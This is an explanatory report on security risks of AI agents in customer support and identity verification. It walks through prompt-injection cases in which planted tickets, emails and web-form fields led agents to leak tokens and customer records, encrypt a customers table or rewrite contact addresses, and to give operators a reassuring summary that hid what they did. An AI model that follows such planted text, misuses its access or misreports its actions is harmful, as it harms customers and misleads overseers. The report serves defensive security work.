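# Security risks of AI agents in customer support and identity verification

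## What these agents do and why a customer's text can steer them

An AI agent is a language model that can call tools, which are functions such as looking up an order, sending an email or changing an account. The model decides which tool to call and with what values. Companies now use agents in customer support, where people write in about orders and accounts, and in identity verification, where people send passport scans and selfies to show who they are. In both settings, the agent reads material the company did not write and then takes actions the company is responsible for.

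In *When AI Agents Take Actions*, Willing (2026) describes older support chatbots as giving scripted answers and passing requests to move money or change data to a human employee, who decided whether to approve them. Newer agents issue refunds, change account details and reset passwords themselves.

### From a message to a result

A chatbot that only answers questions is the simpler case. *GOV.UK Chat*, an official October 2025 record from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, describes the pilot of one that draws its answers from government guidance. The user types a question into the GOV.UK app, and pattern-matching code rejects the question if it finds a phone number, email address or card number. A language model sorts the question by type, and a search over an index of about 100,000 government pages finds passages close to it in meaning. The model writes an answer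 from those passages, and another model pass checks it for tone, quality and stray advice. The app then shows the answer with links to the source pages.

The GOV.UK Chat team had the AI Security Institute try to make the system depart from its intended use. The testers found it generally resilient but could not guarantee that every attempt would fail. A successful attempt would produce a bad answer, since the system makes no decisions and takes no actions for its users.

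An agent runs a language model in a loop, with application code carrying out the model's tool calls. Suppose a shop's customer writes in a chat window that a lamp arrived broken and asks for a refund. The chat window passes the message to the application, ordinary code written by the shop or its supplier. The application assembles a prompt from the shop's instructions, a description of the available tools, the conversation so far and the new message. The model outputs a request to call a tool, such as an order lookup with the order number filled in. The application runs that call against the database, using a credential the shop gave it, adds the order record to the prompt and calls the model again. This time the model may output a call to the refund tool, with an amount. If it does, the application issues the refund and updates the ticket, and the model writes the reply.

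The order number and the amount came from text that the customer helped write. The application accessed the database with its own credential, which does not identify the customer unless a developer arranged for that.

An identity check works similarly. Someone applies for a bank account on a phone, and the app uploads a photograph of a passport and a short selfie video. Optical character recognition (OCR), software that turns an image of text into machine-readable text, extracts the name, date of birth and document number, though some models read the image directly. Other software judges whether the document looks genuine, compares the face with the passport photograph and runs a liveness check, which tests whether the face on camera belongs to a live person who is present. The agent receives the extracted fields and the test results, compares them with the application form and calls tools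 that search sanctions lists or company registers. It then asks the applicant for another document, passes the case to an employee, or writes an outcome into the customer database, and the app tells the applicant what happened. Banks and some other firms do this because the law requires them to check customers' identity and risk, a process known as know your customer (KYC).

### Where firms run them in 2026

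In a 19 March 2026 update to *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025), Meta announced a support assistant that can reset passwords, manage privacy settings, update profiles and report scams when a user asks. Meta's product page, *Customer support*, adds changing contact information and helping people regain access to an account. These actions began on Facebook, with Instagram to follow. In select cases in the US and Canada, Meta had also started to open the assistant to people who cannot log in, so the agent deals with people who have not yet shown any right to the account.

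Airbnb's assistant can cancel a reservation or change its dates from the chat, according to the earnings call quoted in CXM's *Airbnb’s AI Speeds Customer Service, Boosts Profits, Plans for Real World Impact*. Airbnb's *Q1 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026) puts the share of issues resolved without a human agent at over 40%, counting only guests who contacted support through the assistant. Customer Experience Dive reports nearly 45% for the second quarter on much the same base. For the third quarter, a Reuters story, The Straits Times' *Airbnb lifts annual revenue growth forecast on resilient global travel demand* (2026), gives about 40% of all issues, up from one-third in the second quarter on that base. These figures all come from Airbnb, and they do not show how often the assistant changed a booking, because a resolved issue may also be a question about check-in times.

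In retail, L'Oréal has a more cautious arrangement, in which an employee starts the process of issuing a discount code. PYMNTS's *L'Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026) reported in October that advisers used to click through about 15 screens over 10 minutes to issue a code and now type a prompt. The 64% is the company's own figure for case handling time. Shoppers at two of its brands, YSL Beauty and Kiehl's, can track orders and get answers. Suppliers are selling tools that do more. PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026) reported on 1 December that Amazon's cloud business had added refund processing to its customer-service product. Because this is a vendor's announcement, it is evidence of what a retailer can buy.

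In banking, the agents mostly do back-office work. Goldman Sachs has built onboarding agents on Anthropic's Claude model. American Banker's *Goldman equips AI agents to do trade accounting, onboarding* quotes Marco Argenti, the bank's chief information officer, as saying that they review documents, extract the names of people and companies, and determine whether to ask for another document or whether a spouse who co-owns a company needs a separate KYC check. Argenti argues for using a language model because a rules-based system cannot settle exceptions, such as an identity card close to expiry. Goldman keeps a human in the loop, and an analyst at the research firm Forrester told American Banker that the accounting and compliance platforms remain the authoritative records. The agents therefore make a series of small judgements unattended in the middle of the process. JP Morgan has announced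 a more ambitious plan. *Banks eye agentic AI to streamline KYC workflows* reports that the bank plans to have an agent-based onboarding system in production by the end of April and projects that it will cut a process of up to five days to less than a minute.

Public services have stayed closer to simply answering questions. GOV.UK Chat opened quietly on 26 March 2026 and officially on 14 May. The Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs it, reports more than 7,800 users and 15,000 questions between those dates in *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). Anthropic describes a separate, planned GOV.UK assistant that would also guide people through government processes, starting with help for people looking for work. AI News (2026) dates that announcement to 27 January.

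The best available figures do not measure how many firms use agents that change accounts or pay money, but they do cover AI spending and results in customer service. A survey of 199 service leaders by the research firm Gartner (2026), conducted in April and May, found that AI spending rose 38% while service budgets as a whole grew 2%. In an earlier survey of 321 leaders, Gartner (2026) found that 91% were under pressure from their executives to implement AI. In July, Gartner (2026) reported that customers' use of company chatbots had not measurably changed since 2022, and that only 24% of service leaders could show positive financial returns across their AI projects. Firms that are under pressure to deploy AI and have little to show for it so far may find it hard to add security checks that slow customers down.

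### Proofing, authentication and recovery

Several of the powers on these lists depend on knowing who is asking, which a firm can check through identity proofing or authentication. Identity proofing establishes that a new applicant is the real person they claim to be. A bank that has never met the applicant, for example, relies on outside evidence such as a passport. Authentication confirms that someone using an existing account is its holder. The firm doesn't need a passport for this because it can check something already linked to the account, such as a password, a registered phone, or a passkey that the customer unlocks with a fingerprint. It can therefore authenticate a person reliably without knowing their real name.

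Account recovery restores access for a customer who can no longer authenticate in the usual way, for example after losing a phone or forgetting a password. It is inherently the weakest of these procedures because an honest customer lacks the proof the firm would normally ask for, and so looks the same to the firm as a thief who never had it.

The firm has to fall back on other checks. Meta mentions recognition of a usual device and familiar locations, and an optional selfie video, but each has a limit. A customer with a new phone has no familiar device, and a selfie helps only if the firm has a trustworthy picture of the account holder to compare it with. A bank that did proper identity proofing at the start can repeat it, while a social network that let people sign up with an email address has much less to check against.

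Recovery also ends by handing over new credentials, so whoever passes it controls the account. An attacker who can choose between the login page and the recovery route has at least the better of the two chances of success, so a strong login doesn't make up for weak recovery. Firms can make recovery much stronger by requiring a second authenticator registered in advance, or by adding a waiting period and sending a warning to the old address, though this locks some honest people out for longer. But recovery is the procedure under the most pressure to be lenient, because the honest people who use it are already having trouble getting into their accounts. The same pressure applies when an agent resets passwords in seconds.

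### Why the model cannot keep instructions and data apart

Suppose a customer sends a shop this ticket: "My kettle never came. The courier left a card with the words 'mark this order as delivered'. Can you find out where it is?" The shop has instructed its agent to read each ticket and update the status of the order. An employee would see at once that the words on the card are part of the complaint. The model receives the shop's instructions, the customer's question and the courier's words as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments in which a language model reads and writes, and all three contain something that reads like a command. A capable model will usually handle this ticket correctly because training has made the sensible reading more likely, but nothing in its design rules out treating the courier's words as an instruction. The agent could therefore mark the missing order as delivered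 even though nobody is attacking the shop.

This fault looks much like SQL injection, an older one in which an attacker types a database command into a form field and the database executes it. Programmers fixed that with parameterised queries, which send the command and the customer's data separately so that the database cannot execute the data. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that the comparison is misleading because a language model has no separate category for data and only predicts the next token from all the tokens so far. He concludes that developers may never be able to remove prompt injection the way they removed SQL injection.

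Applications label the parts of a prompt, for instance as the operator's text, the user's text or a tool's output. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls such labels and delimiters useful engineering that does not create a hard security boundary. Part of the reason may be that models judge who is speaking by how a text sounds, whatever its label, as Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026).

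Measurements also suggest that language models don't reliably separate instructions from data, though the broadest one is old. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) introduced a score for this ability and tested nine leading models of the time, none of which had a dedicated mechanism for it. Rewriting prompts, optimising them automatically and fine-tuning the models all failed to produce a model that separated the two reliably and remained useful. *ASIDE* (2025) tries to build the distinction into the model by changing its embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens. Ordinary models give a word the same embedding in instructions and in data. ASIDE rotates the embeddings of data so that the two differ from the first step of processing. Its models separated instructions from data better than ordinary ones, even without special safety training.

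A better score does not guarantee that an agent will resist every attack. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) claims to prove mathematically that perfect prevention is impossible in models that place instructions and data in a shared space without enforced separation. The proof does not establish how often an attack succeeds against a given agent, or whether an architecture with real separation could escape the result. For someone deploying an agent on today's commercial models, it is sensible to assume that some hostile text will get through.

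Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker types it to the agent, as a customer could in a chat window, and indirect when the attacker places it in content the agent reads. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV that a recruiter's system will score. In customer support, an attacker could hide the text in an email attachment, a forwarded message, a note in an old ticket or the scan of an identity document. With indirect injection, the attacker may be someone other than the customer, and the customer may not know the text is there.

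### The confused deputy and the privilege gap

Steering a model matters to the extent that the model can do things the attacker cannot. In computer security, a program is called a confused deputy when someone with less authority induces it to use its authority on their behalf. The term dates from N. Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy*, which *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) cites in its study of agent frameworks.

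The original confused deputy was a compiler, a program that translates other programs. It had permission to write usage statistics into a protected directory that also held the billing file. A user asked it to save some debugging output and named the billing file as the destination. The compiler used its own permission to open the file and overwrote the bills. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) retells the case and bases a definition on it. A confused deputy occurs when a deputy exercises a right over an object because of a user's request, and the deputy has that right but the user does not.

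An agent can act as a confused deputy without being tricked. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of an employee who asks an agent to show everyone's salaries. The employee is not allowed to open the personnel database, but the agent is, for administrative work. If the agent answers, it has acted as a confused deputy because it did not check the request against the employee's own rights.

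The privilege gap is everything the agent can do that the customer it serves may not do directly, or Priv(D) minus Priv(U) in the notation above. In the shop example, a signed-in customer may view their own orders and ask for a refund. If the agent's credential can read every order and pay any refund, the gap consists of other people's orders and the shop's money. Part of that gap is intentional, since customers cannot pay themselves refunds and the agent exists to do it for them. The rest is usually there for convenience. Willing describes developers who grant a model broad access to the customer database or billing system when it only needs to read a balance. Scoped access, meaning credentials that let the agent reach only the records and actions the current case needs, removes this second part, but refunds still need a rule enforced outside the model.

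With indirect injection, the gap is wider than it looks because the person who wrote the hostile text may have no rights at the company. David C repeats a rule of thumb from a public exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: a model processing a party's information should drop to that party's privileges. Under this rule, an agent would have no privileged tools while reading email from strangers.

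Agents make the old problem harder to contain. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists three differences from the compiler case: an agent's decisions are probabilistic and depend on the prompt, authority passes along a chain of people, agents and services, and the hostile request arrives inside a document or email. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains a request for payment, and the agent passes this to a finance agent without specifying that the task was read-only. The payment service receives a valid credential and pays. It can confirm which program called it, but not that a stranger's email prompted the call. The payment would be blocked if the read-only limit were passed along with the task and the payment service enforced it.

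### Manipulated model, missing check, false evidence

News coverage tends to label every loss involving an agent as prompt injection. Khaleej Times' *High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation* (2026), a Reuters report on the Instagram account takeovers, uses that label but also quotes Brian Westnedge of the security firm Red Sift, who blames privileged actions without privileged access controls. These are different diagnoses, and a company that acts on the wrong one will spend money on the wrong fix.

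Somebody has manipulated the model if something in the text led it to take an action that an honest, literal-minded clerk with the same instructions and tools would have refused under the company's rule. Training and filtering make manipulation rarer but cannot rule it out, so code outside the model has to limit the damage.

If a human clerk would also have carried out the request, because nobody had provided a way to confirm who was asking, the failure is a missing check outside the model. The attacker may not have used any clever wording, and a more robust model would change little. The fix is code that compares the requester's verified identity with the account before the tool runs, and refuses the request if they do not match.

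False evidence is a separate problem. An agent can follow every rule and run every check, yet still accept a well-forged passport. An attacker can also feed false images into the verification software in place of the camera's, which is called a video injection attack. This is unrelated to prompt injection, and rewording the agent's instructions will not stop it. The defence is to examine the document and the image capture more closely. Whether people would do this better than software is disputed. Argenti told American Banker that people are the easier target, particularly at the end of a shift, and that the best defence combines both. He has an interest in defending his own agent programme, but tired reviewers are a real weakness, and adding a human reviewer does not by itself solve the problem.

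The failures can also occur together. A forged document can contain text that steers the model reading it, and a manipulated model does the most harm where no outside check can stop it. Whether an investigator can tell the failures apart afterwards depends on what the company recorded. Willing observes that logs often show only that the "System" executed a command. An investigator cannot tell from such an entry whether an attacker manipulated the model or nobody had built the check.

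## Tracing what a customer's message can reach

Some hostile text is likely to get through, so a company needs to work out in advance what its author could make the agent do. Simon Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, looks for systems that combine access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. He calls this combination the lethal trifecta and expects the same kind of leak wherever it occurs. Lynch (2025), in *From Prompts to Pwns*, also asks which tools the application invokes once the model has processed the input.

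### Three lists and the paths between them

The mapping takes four steps.

1. List every input a stranger can write to. Ticket text and attachments belong here, and so do form entries, names and other profile fields, and forum comments that feed the help pages. Note who can write to each one and whether the company has confirmed who they are.
2. List every record and tool the agent can reach. Work from the permissions on the agent's credential, because these may be wider than the tool's description.
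3. List every route by which data or money can leave. Replies, emails and refunds are the obvious ones. An image in a reply is another, since the browser that displays it contacts whatever server the image's address names.
4. Mark each path that runs from an input, through a record or tool, to an exit that the writer of the text can use.

People tend to leave items off all three lists. For example, they may miss inputs that the platform enables by default. Adversa AI's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Agent Security Risks*, a security vendor's page about Microsoft's tool for building agents, lists web chat, Teams, email inboxes, SharePoint forms and a programming interface as default channels, with no mandatory login for web chat. A company that set up its agent for email may have opened the others without noticing.

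A chatbot can send messages out through features that people may not think of as tools. Many chatbots will email a customer a transcript of the conversation, and Intigriti's *Hacking AI customer service agents* describes how a tester, Inti De Ceukelaire, used this feature to make an agent write and send phishing emails. Heaton's (2026) *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?* reports that he also forged sender addresses so that the chatbot took him for a genuine customer, and that companies have paid him more than $50,000 in rewards for reporting such flaws. These chatbots did not check that the person chatting owned the address that would receive the email.

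The plan and the real system tend to differ most in the agent's credentials. *Confused Deputies in Slack* (Beede) reports a month of authorised attacks on two production agents that served employees inside the workplace chat program Slack. The agents acted through service accounts with more rights than the employee who was asking. Most of the published evidence on customer-facing agents comes from replicas and test systems, so this report is useful as evidence that the same fault exists in production systems.

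### A payments company's map

This example uses an invented payments company with 2 million customers. Its agent can read tickets, query the customer table, post replies, pay refunds and change contact details. The table holds each customer's name, email address, phone number, postal address and date of birth. Anyone can open a ticket through a web form without logging in, and the company emails them a copy of each reply. The application adds passages from the help pages to the agent's prompt, and some of them come from a public forum. When the agent looks up a payment, the refund tool returns the payment's details, including the reference line the payer typed.

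Besides ticket text and attachments, which are probably all an employee would list from memory, the company has three other inputs. Any account holder can fill in a profile field, any forum member can post a comment, and anyone who sends a customer money can write a reference line that the agent may later read.

The table below gives a selection of the paths.

| Hostile text enters through | What the agent can do | Way out | Does the path join up? | Missing check |
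|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket text or attachment | Query the customer table | Reply in the ticket, with an emailed copy | Yes. A stranger receives other customers' records. | That the records belong to the verified person who opened the ticket |
| Ticket text or attachment | Pay refunds | Payment to the attacker | Yes. The company loses money. | That the payment exists, belongs to the requester and qualifies for a refund |
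| Ticket text or attachment | Change contact details | Security codes and notices sent to the new address | Yes. The attacker can go on to recover the account. | That the account holder approved the change |
| Payment reference line | Pay refunds | Money returned to the payer | Yes. The payer takes back money that an honest customer had earned. | That the customer who received the payment agreed to return it |
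| Forum comment | Change contact details | Security codes and notices sent to the new address | Yes, for any customer whose question brings up that comment. | That the account holder approved the change |
| Profile field | Query the customer table | Reply in an honest customer's ticket | No, because the attacker cannot read that ticket. It joins up if the reply can load an image from an outside server. | That replies load images only from servers the company controls |

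Five inputs and three powers (reading the table, paying refunds and changing contact details) make fifteen pairs, not counting the exits. All fifteen are open because the application puts every input into the same prompt and offers every tool each time. Removing one input from the prompt closes three pairs, and removing one power from the agent closes five. If the company can't do either without losing the service it wanted, it has to rely on the check in the last column.

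How much data an attacker can take depends on the channel it leaves through. The credential gives access to 2 million rows, but a reply can hold only a limited number. Zenity, a security firm whose test is described below, estimated that an agent could leak about 100 rows of a file at a time. At that rate, an attacker would need 20,000 tickets to copy the whole table, and somebody would probably notice, but one ticket would be enough to get one person's home address.

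Most of these paths don't begin with a leak of private data. An attacker can take money through a refund, or start taking over an account by changing its email address. Tests of other agents suggest that altered records are a realistic risk. *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025), from the security vendor Tenable, describes how researchers got a travel-booking agent to reveal card data and book a trip for $0. Petri's *Researchers Discover Major Data-Leak Risk in Microsoft Copilot Studio AI Agents* attributes the altered records to overly broad permissions and ambiguous actions. A tool meant for changing a travel date can also change the price if nobody has restricted which fields it can edit.

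### Two support tickets and a database

TrendAI's *Pwning Agentic AI Part II* describes two 2026 experiments in which the attacker only submitted a support ticket. TrendAI, which sells security products, built both systems for the experiments. They are therefore good evidence that this kind of design can fail, but they cannot show how many companies use it.

The first agent read tickets from a PostgreSQL database and answered them in a comments table that customers could see. The same database held a table of access tokens, which let a person or program into a service without a password. The agent's account could read that table, although customers could not. The agent reached the database through a ready-made connector that was advertised as read-only.

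TrendAI's ticket was worded like an internal work instruction, and the agent followed it in two tool calls. It read every token in the table, then posted them in a comment on the ticket, where the attacker could collect them.

The second call should have been impossible over a read-only connection. The connector started each query in read-only mode, but it accepted several database commands in one call, and the later ones could escape that mode. The database account also had permission to write. Without that permission, the database would have refused the comment whatever the connector let through. This is why the map should base the agent's powers on what its credential permits.

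The connector's maintainers had retired it in July 2025, and the monitoring company Datadog publicly disclosed the flaw in August. A packaged copy with more than 100,000 downloads was still on Docker Hub, a public library of ready-to-run software, when TrendAI reported it on 28 January 2026. Docker confirmed the finding two days later and then removed the copy. At the invented payments company, an attacker would not need a flaw like this, because the agent's ordinary tools include one for posting replies.

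In the second experiment, the agent had a smaller job but more access. A scheduled task started it at intervals to read the newest ticket and assign a priority, with no employee involved. The agent needed to update only one field of one ticket, but its credential let it write to the whole database, including the customers table.

The agent read TrendAI's ticket and encrypted the email column of the customers table, using the database's own encryption functions and a passphrase the attacker had chosen. Then it set the ticket's priority as usual. Customers could no longer log in by email or reset their passwords, and automatic messages bounced. The effect resembled ransomware, in which criminals encrypt a victim's data and demand payment, but nobody had installed malicious software.

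TrendAI reproduced the encryption with six models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. The attack also worked in three agent programs, so the weakness was not limited to one supplier's software. But TrendAI went through seven versions of the ticket before it had one that worked reliably, and it does not give a success rate for each model. All six models date from 2025 or earlier. TrendAI concedes that newer models may refuse this ticket more often, but argues that the exposure remains as long as the agent reads strangers' text and has access to important data.

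No data left the company in this experiment, so a map that marks only complete leaks would have missed it. The map needs one more question for every tool that writes: how many records can a single call change? Suppose the payments company's contact-details tool accepts one customer number and one new address. A hostile ticket can then do a limited amount of damage per call. If the tool accepts a database command instead, one call can overwrite the details of all 2 million customers. (TrendAI exploited the same excess of access in a third experiment, with a passport image in place of the ticket.)

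### An agent that answered any email

Zenity's researchers built and attacked a replica of a customer-service agent that the consultancy McKinsey had made in Microsoft's Copilot Studio. Microsoft had promoted the original agent as an example of what the product could do. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* is the firm's own account of the test. Companies use Salesforce's customer relationship management (CRM) software to keep their customer records. According to Mitchell (2025), in *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records*, the researchers connected the replica to a Salesforce test environment, so no real customer's record was at risk.

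The agent ran whenever an email reached its inbox, whoever had sent it, and no employee had to open or approve anything. It could read a file listing which employee looked after which account, fetch records from Salesforce and send email. In the first stage of the attack, the researchers got it to reveal the names of its files and tools. They then sent it two more emails. It replied to the first with the whole file, about ten rows in the replica, and to the second with dozens of customer records, as many as would fit.

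All three parts of Willison's combination were present, and the data left in a reply to the sender's address. Zenity advises naming the exact addresses that may trigger an agent. That would work for an internal mailbox, but a support address has to accept mail from strangers. The check missing there is whether the records in a reply belong to the person who will receive it.

Zenity reported the flaw on 21 February 2025, and Microsoft issued a fix on 24 April without explaining how it worked. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and paid a reward of $8,000. Zenity concluded from its own tests that Microsoft had mainly added a classifier, a filter that tries to recognise hostile text before the agent reads it. The original messages stopped working, but Zenity maintains that other wordings would get through. If Zenity is right, the fix made it harder to attack the agent through messages but didn't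 change what data the agent could access or how it could send that data out.

Zenity sells security for AI agents and so gains from alarm about them. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) describes many reports by security researchers as overhyped but calls this one sobering. Mitchell reports Zenity's warning that more than 3,500 public agents remain wide open to similar attacks. But in *Pwn the Enterprise*, Zenity's summary of its 2025 conference talk, 3,500 is the number of Copilot Studio agents the researchers found on the internet. Finding an agent does not show that it holds private data or can send it anywhere.

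### A web form that an employee asks about later

Zenity's agent acted as soon as the email arrived. Noma Security, another vendor, showed in 2025 that hostile text can also sit in a database until an employee asks about it. *ForcedLeak* (Nytro, 2025) reposts Noma's account in full. Noma targeted Agentforce, Salesforce's product for building agents, on a system where Noma had enabled a web form that lets website visitors submit their contact details. Salesforce stores each submission as a sales lead, and the form's description field accepts up to 42,000 characters.

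Noma put its instructions in that field. Later, someone acting as an employee asked Agentforce to look at the lead and answer the person's questions, a normal request in a sales office. The agent treated Noma's instructions as part of the task and collected the email addresses of other leads. It then added an image to its answer, with the stolen data in the image's web address. Displaying the answer sent the data to the server at that address.

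Salesforce restricted this route by letting its pages load images only from a list of approved domains, but nobody had checked that it still owned every domain of its own on the list. One had expired, and Noma bought it for $5.

Noma reported the vulnerability on 28 July 2025. Salesforce took back the domain, and on 8 September it began enforcing a list of trusted web addresses for its agents, according to *Agentforce Web-to-Lead Vulnerability Exposed* (Martin, 2025). The Hacker News (2025) quotes Salesforce as saying that the list would prevent prompt injection from making the agents call or generate malicious links. The fix restricted the agents' ability to send data out, which Willison considers the easiest of the three parts to remove.

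Data may be able to leave an agent by more than one route, though. In April 2026, CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) reported that Capsule Security had found new flaws in Copilot Studio and Agentforce. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) describes the Agentforce attack, which again began with a public lead form but this time sent the data out by email. A list of trusted web addresses does not block email. In Copilot Studio, text in a SharePoint form could make a connected agent email customer data to an attacker. According to the official record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-21520* (2026), the attacker needed no login. Security Boulevard reports that Microsoft and Salesforce have patched these flaws.

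In September, Poireault (2026) reported in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* that Zenity had used the same kind of form to get past the trusted-address list. The data left through DNS, the system that computers query to find the server behind a web name. Salesforce fixed this in August. Within about a year, researchers had taken data out of Agentforce through an image, an email and a DNS query, and each time their text came in through a public form. The supplier can block the routes out that it knows about, but only the company using the product knows which others it has connected.

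Some reports make these findings sound like real thefts. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public register of AI incidents, lists the April flaws as exploited in practice. Security Boulevard describes what researchers demonstrated and what attackers could have done, which is the safer reading.

In another of Zenity's tests, the agent changed records, which makes the case similar to the payments company's contact-details tool. *Pwn the Enterprise* describes how the researchers used a public form to file support cases in Salesforce. When a sales employee later asked Einstein, Salesforce's assistant, about open cases, it replaced the email address on every contact record with one the attacker controlled. The company's mail to its customers would then have gone to the attacker first. Salesforce replied that its engineers already knew of the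 problem and were working on it, and closed the report without giving a date.

### Why the controls let the calls through, and what a log would have shown

The agents in these tests used valid credentials to call tools that their owners had given them, without breaking into anything. Ordinary security controls are not designed to detect such calls.

A web application firewall checks incoming requests for signs of known attacks, such as database commands typed into a form. A strict rule might catch TrendAI's first ticket, which contained database commands, so TrendAI slightly overstates its case when it argues that a firewall would detect only harmless text in its tickets. But an attacker can also write instructions in everyday language, without such commands, and a filter that blocked every ticket containing a request would also block legitimate customers.

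Permission checks fail for a different reason. When TrendAI's agent asked for the tokens, the database confirmed that the agent's account could read that table. It had no information about who had written the ticket, so it could not check whether that person should see the tokens. A permission check would not have stopped the email tool in Zenity's replica either, because the tool was meant to send email. Tamir Ishay Sharbat, who carried out the Zenity research, said in a talk quoted by mbgsec (2025) that platforms often filter the model's input and output, but that "there's no filter between the LLM and its tools".

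A log can reveal the attack if it connects each tool call to the ticket that prompted it. Two cases at the payments company might look like this.

| Recorded for each case | Ordinary question about an account | Steered ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Who opened the ticket | Customer 1204551, signed in | An unverified email address |
| What the agent requested | The record of customer 1204551 | Customer records, with no customer number |
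| Rows returned | 1 | 100 |
| Whose rows they were | The person who opened the ticket | 100 other customers |
| Where the reply went | Customer 1204551 | The unverified email address |

The agent's permissions allow every entry in the right-hand column, so the attack becomes visible only when a person or program compares the entries. If the company keeps them in separate systems with no shared ticket number, an investigator may never connect them. For the Agentforce flaw, Nudge Security's *ForcedLeak indirect prompt injection in Salesforce Agentforce* (2025) suggests a similar comparison, looking for outside links in the agent's answers and for unusual queries soon after an employee opens a lead.

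A database's own audit log is less helpful. After the encryption experiment, it would have correctly shown that the agent's account encrypted the emails, but this wouldn't have identified the attacker. PostgreSQL's write-ahead log records changes to the stored data, not the text of commands. TrendAI mistakenly says that it keeps executed commands word for word, and suggests recovering the passphrase from it. Archived copies of the write-ahead log can still help a company restore the database to a moment before the attack, if it also has a backup to start from. PostgreSQL can record the text of commands in a separate statement log, but this is off by default. Someone has to turn it on in advance and protect it, since it will contain customers' data.

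The company should also keep an exact copy of what the model read, stored where neither the agent nor the customer can change it. TrendAI points out that its attacker could have edited or deleted the ticket afterwards. The agent's own account of its work can't replace this copy. TrendAI's prompt had told the agent not to explain its database operations, so the operator saw only a reassuring final sentence after the agent had encrypted every customer's email address.

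## Confirming who is asking before an account is changed

Several of the worst paths on the payments company's map did not include a check that the account holder had approved the change. Attackers found this kind of gap in Instagram's account recovery in spring 2026. Meta had to report the failure to US state regulators, so the case is better documented than most.

### The Instagram takeovers

Meta ran an AI-assisted tool called High Touch Support for people locked out of Instagram. Users could request a password reset link by email. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to Nebraska's attorney general, explains that the system should have compared the address the person gave with the one on the account and rejected the request if they differed. Because of a bug, it sent the link to the address the person gave. Whoever opened the link could choose a new password. They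 could then log in, unless the account had two-factor authentication (2FA), which asks for a second proof such as a code sent to a phone.

The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) records that the breach began on 17 April and was discovered on 31 May, so attackers had just over six weeks before Meta noticed. It lists 20,225 people affected, 30 of them in Maine. Meta counted users who had no 2FA, whose password was reset through the tool, and whose account an unauthorised person had probably entered. It calls the total an upper bound because some of the people who reset a password may have been the account's real owner. SecurityWeek reports that Meta gave the same caveat for its count of 37 users in Nebraska.

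An intruder could read the owner's direct messages, contact details and date of birth. Meta does not know what, if anything, intruders looked at. Meta's *Notice of security incident* (2026), written for users on 12 June, says an intruder may also have reached Facebook and Threads accounts connected to the Instagram account. The missing check therefore put accounts at risk on services unrelated to the recovery tool.

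Meta turned the tool off on 31 May and cancelled all outstanding reset links from the faulty route, since a link already in an attacker's inbox would otherwise have kept working. It then required a security check on the affected accounts and told their owners to reset their passwords. In the 5 June letter, Meta promised to repair the address check before relaunching the tool and to review similar recovery routes on its other platforms. A week later, it told users that it had fixed the bug.

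The known victims include the dormant Obama White House account, the cosmetics chain Sephora and a senior official in the US Space Force. According to *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (Isaac and Tan, 2026), a New York Times report based on internal Meta documents, the attackers also took over and changed more than 3,500 usernames. Short usernames can sell for large sums, which gave criminals a reason to look for this kind of flaw.

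### Where the accounts conflict

Press reports disagree about whether 2FA protected anyone. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* reported that the attackers bypassed it entirely. Meta contradicted this in its letter, and so did the hackers who released a video of the attack. According to Krebs on Security (2026), they said the attack failed on every account with multi-factor authentication (MFA, the broader term that includes 2FA). They had no obvious reason to make Meta look better, so even a code sent by text message was probably enough to stop the attack.

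2FA stopped the login but not the password reset, so an owner with 2FA could still have found that their password no longer worked. 2FA would also have protected nobody if the same tool had been able to switch it off, and a recovery agent may well need that ability because people lose phones.

The larger figure comes from Isaac and Tan, who report that about 34,000 accounts were affected and 20,000 of those were breached. The number breached is consistent with the figure Meta gave regulators. The other 14,000 may be accounts where somebody triggered a reset but never got in, though this is a guess, as neither Meta nor the newspaper has explained the difference. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, from this week in security, says Meta notified "at least" 20,225 people, but that number is an upper bound. The Decoder's *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected over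 to 20,000 accounts* describes it as both an upper and a lower bound.

The date of the first fix is less certain. The Decoder's earlier article reports that Meta shipped an emergency fix on the evening of Friday 29 May. Krebs on Security reports that word of the method spread on Telegram on 31 May and that the patch came over the weekend. Meta told regulators that it discovered the problem on 31 May and disabled the tool that day. If the Friday date is right, somebody at Meta knew about the flaw two days before the company's official date of discovery. One team may have made a partial repair before the company understood the scale of the problem, but nobody has published evidence of that. Meta's date is better supported, because it is in a signed letter to a regulator and the Friday date seems to come from a security blog, The CyberSec Guru. The same blog traces the first mention of the method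 on Telegram to late March, about three weeks before Meta's start date.

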